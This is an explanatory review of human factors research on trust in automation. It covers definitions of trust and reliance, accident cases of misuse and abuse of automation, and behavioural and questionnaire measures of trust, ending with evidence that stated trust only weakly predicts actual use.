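# Human trust in automation and how it shows up in decisions to use it

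## Trust, automation and the decision to use it

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examine trust in automation by asking when people rely on an automated aid, when they turn its help down, and whether either choice fits what the aid can do. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with each other. In the 1980s, Bonnie Muir, one of the first to concentrate on the subject, took her hypotheses from research on trust between people. The machines have since changed from autopilots and process controllers to chatbots and software agents, but much of the vocabulary has lasted. Its main source is a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*.

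*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an early experiment in which John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between automatic and manual control whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control.

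Suppose the subsystem is a pump whose flow rate has begun to drift. The operator can leave the automatic controller on or set the rate by hand. This is an automation usage decision, which *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) defines as a choice between relying on automation and using a manual or less technologically advanced means of control. Leaving the controller on is reliance, which is any behaviour that acts on the automation's output or leaves a task to it. Reliance also includes following a machine's recommendation and delegation, where a person hands over, unprompted, a task they could do themselves. The operator's attitude to the controller is trust, and her belief that she can run the pump by hand is self-confidence. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since much automation has many modes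 and people rely on it by degrees.

### Automation, agents and teammates

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. Lee and See define it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Their definition is more useful for recent systems because it also covers work that no human ever did. They use "agent" to mean either automation or another person that actively interacts with the environment on someone's behalf.

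An agent teammate is a software agent or robot that has its own role in a team and whose work the human's result depends on. The pump controller is not a teammate in this sense, because although the operator depends on it, it would hold the flow steady whether or not she did her job. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021) requires a machine teammate to have a high level of agency and the ability to communicate. It treats interdependence as the core of teamwork, with people and machines taking on roles, dividing up linked tasks, and sharing responsibility for the outcome. In an extreme case, a person and a robot push a box together, and the box goes off course if either one mistimes the push.

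*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022) lists four degrees of dependence: pooled (each member works alone), sequential (one waits for the other to finish), reciprocal (they take turns on parts of a task) and team (they work at the same time, perhaps on joint actions). Strong mutual dependence seems to begin with turn-taking. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) reserves the word "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration combined with social bonding. A software agent could easily have a role and a partner who needs its work without meeting that definition.

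### Two definitions of trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Calling trust an attitude places it in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. People form beliefs from information and experience, then evaluate those beliefs, partly by feeling, to form an attitude. The attitude inclines them towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A pump operator has seen the controller hold the flow steady for two shifts (belief), is comfortable with it (attitude), means to leave it on tonight (intention) and does so (behaviour). But an operator who trusts a controller and intends to use it may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

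Uncertainty means that the operator cannot predict everything the controller will do. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex for an operator to understand completely and when procedures do not cover the situation. If she understood the controller completely, she could calculate what it would do. Vulnerability means that she has something to lose, such as a batch of juice that could spoil. If nothing she cared about depended on the pump, she would not need to trust it.

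The other standard definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The truster expects the other party to do something important to them, and is willing whether or not they can monitor or control that party. In the model, a person first judges someone's ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, profit aside) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). Those judgments, together with a general propensity to trust, produce trust. The person acts on it only if it is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. For example, a supervisor takes such a risk by letting an employee handle an important account, and the outcome then changes the supervisor's view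 of the employee's ability, benevolence and integrity.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. To an observer, this would look the same as cooperation based on trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees will not want to bring him any.

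Lee and See class this willingness as an intention, one step nearer to behaviour than the attitude they define as trust. The gap may be smaller than this, since Mayer and colleagues at one point call the willingness an attitude. They write that risk arises only when someone acts on the willingness. Both accounts therefore treat trust as separate from behaviour and prior to it. Mayer and colleagues conclude that researchers need a survey or something like it to measure trust, because observed behaviour measures only risk taking. Inferring trust from behaviour therefore requires a further argument.

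The management definition of trust may not apply to machines at all, because Mayer and colleagues restrict it to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition. By this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See avoid this problem by restating the grounds of trust in terms that suit a machine. They replace ability with performance (what the automation does and how reliably) and integrity with process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation). Benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it and whether people use it as they intended), so any good will belongs to the designers.

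Some philosophers argue that real trust needs a partner capable of good will or of responding to commitments, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), who report this argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whatever it is. In one preprint, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is enough to justify studying the attitude, but it does not refute the philosophers, whose claim is about what trust is rather than how people talk.

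### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is how much a machine or person deserves trust, based on its actual competence, consistency and purpose. Mayer and colleagues, however, mostly write about the qualities that the truster perceives. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, since people can mistake a sound system for an unreliable one, or the reverse. They also find mixed evidence on whether making an AI system's workings easier to interpret raises people's trust in it.

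Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same. If a sensor in a pump controller becomes inaccurate, the controller is less trustworthy, but an operator who doesn't notice will trust it as much as before and leave it on. If the controller is sound but a colleague tells her that the same model flooded another plant, her trust may drop, yet she may still rely on it because another subsystem needs all her attention. She may also stop relying on a controller she trusts as much as ever, and run the pump by hand, because her supervisor wants her to keep in practice.

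Researchers find similar gaps between reported trust and behaviour outside invented plants. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but still did not use it, perhaps because they were anxious about new technology or the stakes looked high. In a cross-cultural preprint, by contrast, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgments about as much on the advice of either. This result needs some caution, because researchers often treat a change of mind after advice as persuasion and not as trusting behaviour.

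Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect behaviour. A researcher who equated the two would attribute all of these effects to trust. Distinguishing trust from trustworthiness is just as necessary, because otherwise researchers could not ask about calibration, the match between trust or reliance and what the automation can do.

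### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for good and bad ways of interacting with automation. They define use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. A pilot therefore uses the autopilot both when turning it on for the cruise and when turning it off to land by hand.

Misuse is overreliance on automation. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. Lee and See recount that its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and that it had drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening. None of the 1,509 people aboard was injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features"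 of the bridge first in its account of the probable cause.

Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In another case, in Maryland in January 1987, a Conrail freight crew passed a stop signal and moved into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at 120 mph or more. Sixteen people died. Somebody had put duct tape over the whistle that should have alerted the crew to restrictive signals. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) to Conrail, investigators could not establish who did it, though they remarked that the shrill sound could be irritating. In its full report, the Board chiefly blamed the engineer's impairment from marijuana and the absence of automatic safety backups, and listed the muted whistle among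 the contributing factors.

Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function, or impose the automation, without properly considering the effects on human performance. In November 1995, after a rise in flat spots on train wheels, managers of Washington's Metrorail ended routine manual driving, even in bad weather. On 6 January 1996, a train under automatic control failed to stop on slippery rails at its terminus, continued into the yard and struck a parked train, killing the operator.

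The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) explains that the brakes had performed as well as their design allowed. The automatic control system was safe only if trains could always slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the specification for the anti-slide unit required only 0.88 on very slippery track. Managers had made automatic operation the standard in all weather without fully understanding this mismatch, which left operators little say in whether to use it. The Board also worried that operators who did not regularly practice manual operation would lose the proficiency and self-confidence they would need without the automation. Parasuraman and Riley expected such effects, warning that abuse of automation by designers and managers can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

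### Hits, misses and false alarms

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. An alarm system has four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm during a fault, a miss (they write "omission") is silence during a fault, a false alarm is an alarm without a fault, and a correct rejection is silence without a fault. The fictional counts below describe a pump alarm over 1,000 hours, 20 of which contain a fault.

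| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| Alarm silent | 2 misses | 882 correct rejections | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alarm catches 90% of the faults (18 of 20) and sounds in only 10% of the fault-free hours (98 of 980). Yet an operator who goes to the pump at every alarm finds a fault about 16% of the time (18 of 116). This is because the base rate is low, meaning that faults are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 hours contained a fault, an alarm with the same two percentages would produce 180 hits and 80 false alarms, and 69% of its alarms would be real.

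Suppose designers make the alarm less sensitive, which cuts false alarms from 98 to 20 and hits from 18 to 14. Now 41% of alarms are real, but the system misses six faults instead of two. Parasuraman and Riley complain that designers often set the sensitivity without considering the base rate. Operators then learn to ignore the alarm, which Dzindolet and colleagues, following earlier work on alarms, call the "cry wolf" effect.

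Whether ignoring it is a mistake depends on how bad an unattended fault is compared with the trips needed to catch it. With the counts in the table, the operator makes about 6.4 trips to the pump for each real fault (116 divided by 18). If an unattended fault is worse than making that many trips, she should go every time, even though it is irritating, and staying put is disuse.

Compliance means going to the pump when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms make compliance wasteful, and misses make reliance dangerous. In the table, silence is correct 882 times out of 884, so the same operator could reasonably doubt the alarm whenever it sounds and depend on it completely whenever it is silent.

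## Measuring trust by what people do

Experimenters cannot observe trust directly, but they can make participants choose whether to follow a machine and record the choice. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) counted thirty methods that researchers use to measure trust, nine of them behavioural. Like Mayer and colleagues, they hold that behaviour measures risk-taking, not trust itself. They call this an inverse problem because researchers must infer the causes from the behaviour, and trust is only one of those causes.

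### What makes an act informative

A researcher can learn little about trust from what a participant does unless the participant has something to lose, has a real choice, and cannot be sure what the machine will do.

Experimenters create stakes with money or with a story. Lee and Moray put bonuses at stake in their juice plant, and other researchers have had participants plan routes for virtual convoys that might come under attack. Participants can't be hurt in a simulated attack, so how vulnerable they feel depends on how seriously they take the story. Payments are real but usually small. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted from eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost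 2 cents for each wrong one. A worker who thought the model was 10 percentage points more likely to be right than she was could therefore expect to gain 0.7 cents per prediction by following it (10% of the 7-cent difference). Earlier research suggests that payments like these motivate people to do well, but they are unlikely to make people as cautious as a pilot or a doctor.

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers and found that researchers had not fully built vulnerability and the other elements of trust into their experiments. Some of these experiments may therefore have measured something other than trust.

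The participant also needs a real alternative to the automation. The Washington train operators used the automation all day, but this was not evidence that they trusted it, because their managers had ended routine manual driving. Participants must be able to do the task reasonably well themselves, since someone who can only guess has little reason not to follow the model. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive texts because unaided people were right only 51% of the time, about chance, while the model was right 87%. In their own experiment, on predicting whether people earned over $50,000, they trained the workers and told them how often people with each attribute earned that much, so that the workers would perform about as well as the model.

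Following a machine involves trust only if the person is uncertain whether it is right. People take no risk by accepting an aid's answer if they have already worked out the same answer themselves or know that the aid never errs. Experimenters therefore usually make the aid err sometimes and leave participants to work out, at least partly, when it does.

### Time engaged, overrides and delegation

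The oldest measure, which suits machines that run continuously, is the share of time the machine spends under automatic control, calculated from a log of its mode. An operator who runs the pump controller for 90 minutes of a two-hour session scores 0.75. She would get the same score whether she turned it on once and left it on or switched it on and off thirty times. Lee and Moray suggested that operators lean towards manual control but are reluctant to change modes, so the score may partly reflect inertia. A heavy workload can also raise the score.

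The reverse measure is the override rate, which is the number of times a person takes control from the machine divided by the number of chances to do so. When researchers measured this in self-parking cars, drivers who distrusted the system more took over more often. But a driver may also brake because a child has run behind the car, and intervening is easier when she has little else to do. A low rate is ambiguous too, because a driver who has stopped watching will not intervene either. Researchers who study complacency (relying on automation without monitoring it enough) therefore let the automation fail and record the share of failures that the person detects.

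To measure delegation, experimenters record the share of tasks a person hands to a machine out of those they could have done themselves. Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a strong sign of trust because the person actively gives up control. They add that delegating requires a person to trust the machine more than their own ability, which seems too strong. Someone might give a dull report to a program that she thinks is slightly worse than herself because she wants to save time.

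Zhang and colleagues used a stricter variant, which they call blind delegation. Some of their workers had to choose between giving their own answer and letting the model decide, without seeing the model's prediction. Workers usually see the prediction and can accept it because it seems plausible, but these workers could judge only the model. The experimenters still prompted the choice on every trial, whereas someone with a new software agent has to think of delegating without a prompt.

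### Checking and speed

Before following a machine, people can often check the evidence behind its output, such as the gauge behind an alarm or the image behind a diagnosis. The measure of trust is the share of outputs a person checks, and more checking counts as less trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI system, though the association was small.

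How much people check also depends on the time and effort it takes. If checking takes almost none, a careful person may check everything, including the output of a machine she trusts. Some experimenters therefore impose a penalty for checking, such as 30 seconds, but a participant in a hurry may then skip the check whether or not she trusts the machine. People with too little to do may check routinely because they are bored.

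Researchers also infer trust from two measures of speed. Decision time runs from the appearance of a recommendation to the person's decision about it, and a short one counts as a sign of trust because the person did not stop to deliberate. Response time runs from an event that the automation should have handled to the person's reaction, as when a self-driving car fails to brake and the driver has to. A long response time counts as a sign of trust because the driver had stopped paying attention. Hard problems, tiredness and slow movement also lengthen both. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether trust affects response time.

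### Alarms and silence

Alarms require two measures, compliance with the alarm and reliance on its silence. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, drew this distinction in papers of 2001 and 2004. Compliance is the share of alarms a person acts on, and reliance on silence is the share of silent periods in which the person takes no action. The pump alarm described earlier sounded in 116 of 1,000 hours. If the operator went to the pump for 58 of those alarms and stayed away in 840 of the 884 silent hours, her compliance was 50% and her reliance on silence was 95%.

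Meyer's distinction suggests that compliance and reliance might vary independently. False alarms would make people doubt only the alarms, and misses would make them doubt only the silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that they published as a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. The students did 20 practice trials and then 80 trials of 30 seconds each. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of those 80.

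One group had no aid, and a second had a voice alarm that was always right. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students with imperfect alarms which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect alarm | False-alarm group | Miss group |
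|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the key after a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Seconds to respond in those trials | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Did not press when silence was correct | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 or less | 131 or less | 243 | 182 |

Misses harmed only one of the two responses. Students whose alarm missed some failures answered it as fast as students with a perfect alarm, but they did worse at tracking, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge when the alarm was silent. They had good reason to look, and they caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

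False alarms harmed both compliance and reliance. The false-alarm group still pressed the key after 93% of true alarms, so their compliance looks almost intact if we only count key presses. But they took four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect alarm, probably because they read the gauge before pressing. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, although silence was never wrong in their condition. Only these joystick data show that they were looking elsewhere, since they correctly refrained from pressing the key during silences about as often as the group with the perfect alarm (92% against 93%).

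Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole aid is error-prone. They also suggest that students looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, but that should have made their responses faster, and they were slow. This second explanation still deserves some weight because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and a student who expects an alarm nine times out of ten may watch the gauge during the silence without doubting the silence. Each group had only eight students, and the experimenters dropped one from the miss group.

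Later evidence is mixed, and Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, lists studies on both sides. In his own experiment, five groups of 25 people adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to how often each was right. His meta-analysis of earlier studies treated checking as a third possible response, alongside following the alarm and ignoring it. The more often alarms were real, the more often people followed them without checking, and the same held for silence. When the automation did worse, people checked more. Checking seemed to depend more strongly on how often silence was right than on how often alarms were, but the difference was only marginally significant.

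A researcher who records only whether people acted on an alarm can therefore mistake caution for distrust, or miss caution altogether. Schuler describes a series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants who could not check alarms ignored many of them when few were real. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, but they went back to ignoring alarms when the experimenters made their other task harder.

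### Agreement and switching

Many current systems advise on one case after another, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The simplest measure of trust in them is the agreement fraction, the number of cases in which the person's final answer matches the aid's, divided by all cases. It requires no special design, but as a result it also counts agreement that would have occurred without the aid, since two competent judges often reach the same answer independently.

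To find out whether the aid made a difference, the experimenter can ask for the person's own answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. The experimenter can then calculate the switch fraction, the share of cases in which the person switches from their first answer to the aid's. This method comes from research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that in this research, a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice.

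Suppose Ana and Ben each check 20 luggage scans for weapons with an automated aid, and each gives a first answer before seeing the aid's.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the aid's | 18 | 10 |
| First answer differed, then switched to the aid's | 0 | 8 |
| First answer differed, and kept it | 2 | 2 |
| Final answers that match the aid's | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 90% |
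| Switch fraction | 0 of 2 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Ana and Ben agree with the aid equally often, but only Ben has deferred to it. Their records would have been identical if the experimenter had shown the aid's verdicts along with the scans. Ana may still trust the aid, since its verdicts so often match her own, and she had only two chances to defer to it. The switch fraction is a poor measure of trust for people who rarely disagree with the aid.

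The switch fraction also depends on its denominator. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes the switch percentage as a share of all trials, which would give Ben 40% (8 of 20). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's, as the table does. This seems better, since nobody can switch to an answer they already hold. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) interprets a high switch fraction the opposite way, as rejection of the vehicle's decisions and reliance on oneself. Anyone comparing switch fractions across studies has to check what each study counted.

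People also switch for reasons other than trust in the aid. Ben may have been unsure of his first answers, or may have changed his mind on a second look. An experimenter can estimate the effect of second looks by having another group answer twice without advice. Switching also depends on what people know about the aid. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants predicted whether people earned more than $100,000, with advice from a model. Some learned that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted the lower income and did much worse when it predicted the higher. When they were unsure and the model was confident, these participants switched to its low predictions 89% of the time and to its high ones 41% of the time. A group without this information switched 60% and 57% of the time. Averaging the two rates gives 65% for the informed group and about 59% for the other, which hides most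 of the difference between them.

### Advice before or after one's own answer

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice in the right cases. Twenty used a multi-step procedure, and four showed the advice together with the question (some used both). They point out that agreement with the advice does not by itself show how the advice influenced people.

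Showing the advice at once is closer to how people use many systems, such as a satnav, which suggests a route before the driver has chosen one. Asking for an answer first may also change the behaviour the researcher wants to observe, since people who have worked through a case and committed to an answer have more reason to defend it. If so, the multi-step design will make people look more independent than they would be at work. It also cannot show how advice affects the way someone examines a case, for example whether an inspector stops searching a scan once the aid has marked it as safe.

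When the advice comes with the question, the researcher needs a control group that judges the same cases without the aid. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the researchers used both methods on different datasets. Where they had first answers, they took the cases of disagreement and counted how often people accepted the advice. Where they did not, they estimated acceptance by dividing the change between the groups by the change that was possible:

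acceptance = (agreement with the aid − agreement in the control group) / (1 − agreement in the control group)

If Ana and Ben are typical, unaided people match the aid's verdict on 28 of 40 scans (70%) and aided people on 36 (90%). Acceptance is then 20 points out of a possible 30, or 67%. This matches the table's 8 switches in 12 disagreements, but the researcher can no longer tell that all eight were Ben's, because the method gives only an average over people.

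The researchers made this calculation for each case and then averaged the results, which required some awkward choices. They set acceptance to zero when the whole control group already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average even though those cases gave no chance to accept or reject advice. They also set it to zero when the aided group had moved away from the advice, which raises the average.

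### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a price, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. Someone who values a used car at $8,000, hears $10,000 from an AI system and settles on $9,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) note that researchers on explainable AI have used this measure for trust, and argue that it measures reliance. They seem right, since a person could settle on the midpoint because she respects the system, doubts herself or always splits the difference. An average of 0.5 over many rounds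 could also come from someone who adopts the advice half the time and ignores it otherwise.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, although such advice may make the person much more confident. It can also give extreme values when the two are close. If the car's owner starts at $8,000, hears $8,020 and settles on $8,100, her weight of advice is 5. If she hears $10,000 and moves away from it, to $7,800, her weight of advice is −0.1.

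In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the researchers dealt with this in two ways. One was to discard rounds in which the advice lay within five units of the first estimate, and to cut off the remaining ratios at 0 and 1. This removes absurd values, but it also turns anyone who moved away from the advice into someone who merely ignored it. The other was to find the single weight between 0 and 1 that best predicts all of the moves, by minimising the sum over rounds of

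(final estimate − first estimate − weight × (advice − first estimate))²

Apart from the limits at 0 and 1, this amounts to averaging the ratios with each round weighted by the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate. A round with a gap of 50 counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 5. Rounds with small gaps no longer distort the result, but a few rounds with large gaps may determine it, and people may treat surprising advice differently from advice close to their own view.

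### Money in a trust game

Joyce Berg and colleagues introduced the trust game in 1995 to study trust between people. A participant receives, say, $10 and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the partner decides how much to give back. Trust is measured as the share of her money that she sends. If she sends $6, the partner receives $18 and can return enough to leave her better off or keep everything.

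Kohn and colleagues report that researchers have used the trust game with automation as the partner, usually after participants have worked with the machine for a while, so that the amount they send reflects trust built up during the work. The stakes are clear and participants are free to send nothing, but they may send money because they are generous, like to gamble, or think they are supposed to. Experimenters can control for a taste for gambling by offering participants the same bet with a lottery in place of the partner.

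The game also suits some machines poorly because it mainly tests what the management model calls benevolence. The partner's willingness to share matters more than any skill. An operator could think a pump controller is excellent and still have no idea why it would keep or return money. The game fits machine partners whose choices affect the participant's earnings much better than it fits controllers and alarms.

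### Questionnaires and bodily signals

Most researchers ask people directly how much they trust a system. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, only about 26% of studies of appropriate trust (trust that fits what the system can do) used behavioural measures. The most popular published questionnaire is a scale that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues developed in 2000 by grouping words that people associate with trust. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The researcher reverses the ratings of the distrustful statements and takes the average. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers used home-made questions even more often, frequently a single question about how much the person trusts the system. They also cite evidence that the Jian scale is biased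 towards positive answers and less sensitive than some others.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on present-day applications. In each of two studies, 270 people read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Some read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, others about one that did not. People gave clearly higher scores to the better systems. Those who tend to trust machines mostly gave higher scores, while a tendency to trust other people mostly made no difference. The scale's statements fell into two groups, perhaps because trust and distrust are separate attitudes, or only because some statements are worded negatively.

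The researchers then cut the scale to three statements about confidence in the system, its reliability, and whether one can trust it. This shorter scale performed about as well in two further studies with 182 and 180 people. Three questions interrupt the work much less than twelve, so researchers can ask them repeatedly and track how trust changes.

In all four studies, the trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. But participants judged only a description, and they rated their trust and their intentions within the same few minutes. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure actual behaviour, so the studies do not show whether trust ratings predict use.

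Researchers can ask people directly about their trust with a questionnaire, but not with a behavioural measure. Scharowski and colleagues warn against inferring reliance from ratings alone or trust from behaviour alone. Kohn and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure together and monitoring workload and risk for changes.

Physiological measures don't require asking people questions and can track them from moment to moment. Eye tracking is the most useful. People tend to look at what an automated system is doing more often when they trust it less, so their glances measure a kind of checking that takes almost no effort. Researchers have also tried skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity. Skin conductance and heart rate respond to stress and mental effort from any source, and Kohn and colleagues advise against relying on either as a main measure until it is better validated.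 They consider recordings of brain activity promising for studying how trust arises, but too demanding and uncertain for routine experiments.

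## How well stated trust predicts use

Patton (2023) reviewed the published evidence in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* and found a weak link between how much people say they trust automation and how much they use it. A journal version followed, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024). Researchers would need a strong link to ask people a few questions about trust instead of building a task and logging what they do. They would also need one to treat use as a measure of trust, as many have done.

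### The average correlation

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for papers on trust together with "dependence", "compliance" or "reliance". Patton included only papers whose experimenters had asked people about their trust and had also recorded their use of the automation, either by logging when they turned it on or by counting how often they agreed with it. Papers that reported only people's accuracy were excluded. The dissertation lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and use, from ten papers.

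Correlations between trust ratings and use average .15, where 0 would mean that ratings don't help predict use and 1 that they predict it exactly. Ratings therefore account for about 2% of the variation in use (.15 squared). If ratings and use both follow the usual bell curve, someone with an above-average trust rating has about a 55% chance of being an above-average user, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

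The individual correlations range from −.23 to .71, but both extremes come from small samples. The .71 is from a 1996 experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray with six participants, and a correlation of −.16 comes from the same paper. With six people, a result of .71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.2 to nearly 1.

The average correlation is more reliable, though its exact size is uncertain and no estimate makes the link look strong. Patton gives .15 in the results and .13 in the discussion. Weighting the 25 correlations by their numbers of participants gives .16, but one paper carries about half the weight, and without it the figure drops to .10. Another paper reported the size of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one, which probably raises the average slightly.

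Some researchers find that trust predicts use. Drzakowski had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with an automatic screener they could use or ignore. Trust had a significant positive effect on use. This is compatible with the review, because a correlation as small as .13 is statistically significant in a sample of 253.

Patton separately averaged four correlations between trust and visual monitoring and got −.14, meaning that people who trusted the automation more watched it slightly less. In one of the four studies, participants had to deliberately open extra information, and the more trusting ones opened more of it. Patton set this study aside because opening and interpreting information takes more effort than a glance. The other three correlations average −.31, so trust accounts for about 10% of the variation in monitoring.

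Patton suggests that monitoring may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but 41 people are too few to establish it. Two of the three correlations come from the same 35 people and the third from Muir and Moray's six, and leaving out the study that found the opposite more than doubled the average correlation.

### Seventeen Army aviators

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested the link between stated trust and use with 17 active-duty aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes on a simulator, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time.

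The aviators could hand any task to the automation at any time, which the researchers counted as delegation. When performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt also offered automation. The researchers recorded whether the aviator accepted and called this compliance, although it differs from answering an alarm. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in Jian's 12-item scale.

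Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings after the trials. Neither questionnaire came close to significantly predicting how long they left the automation on, whether they delegated or whether they accepted prompts. Reliability made no significant difference to use either. The researchers suggest that the aviators considered both reliability levels good enough, but five minutes of doing four tasks at once may also have been too short to notice the difference.

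Delegation depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Trials in which the aviator delegated it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 | 35% |

Workload predicted whether aviators accepted prompts. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. Each extra 10% of time under automation went with a task score about one point higher, although the aviators did not report a lighter workload.

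Aviators spent more time under automation when they delegated a task than when they accepted a prompt, which Ranes and colleagues attribute to the aviators' sense of control. A simpler explanation is that prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so aviators who waited for one had less of the trial left.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, but a sample of 17 people is too small to estimate its size well. Even if the correlation in a sample of 17 is exactly zero, the true one could be anywhere between about −.48 and .48. If the true correlation is .15, as in Patton's review, a study of this size would have about a 9% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require roughly 350 people. The four ratings per aviator add some information about trust during the trials, but much less than ratings from four times as many aviators would.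 The null result is therefore consistent with no link, a weak one or a moderate one. The effect of the task, however, was large enough to detect even in this sample.

### Why trust and use come apart

Patton draws on a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping them or when they have little freedom to decide.

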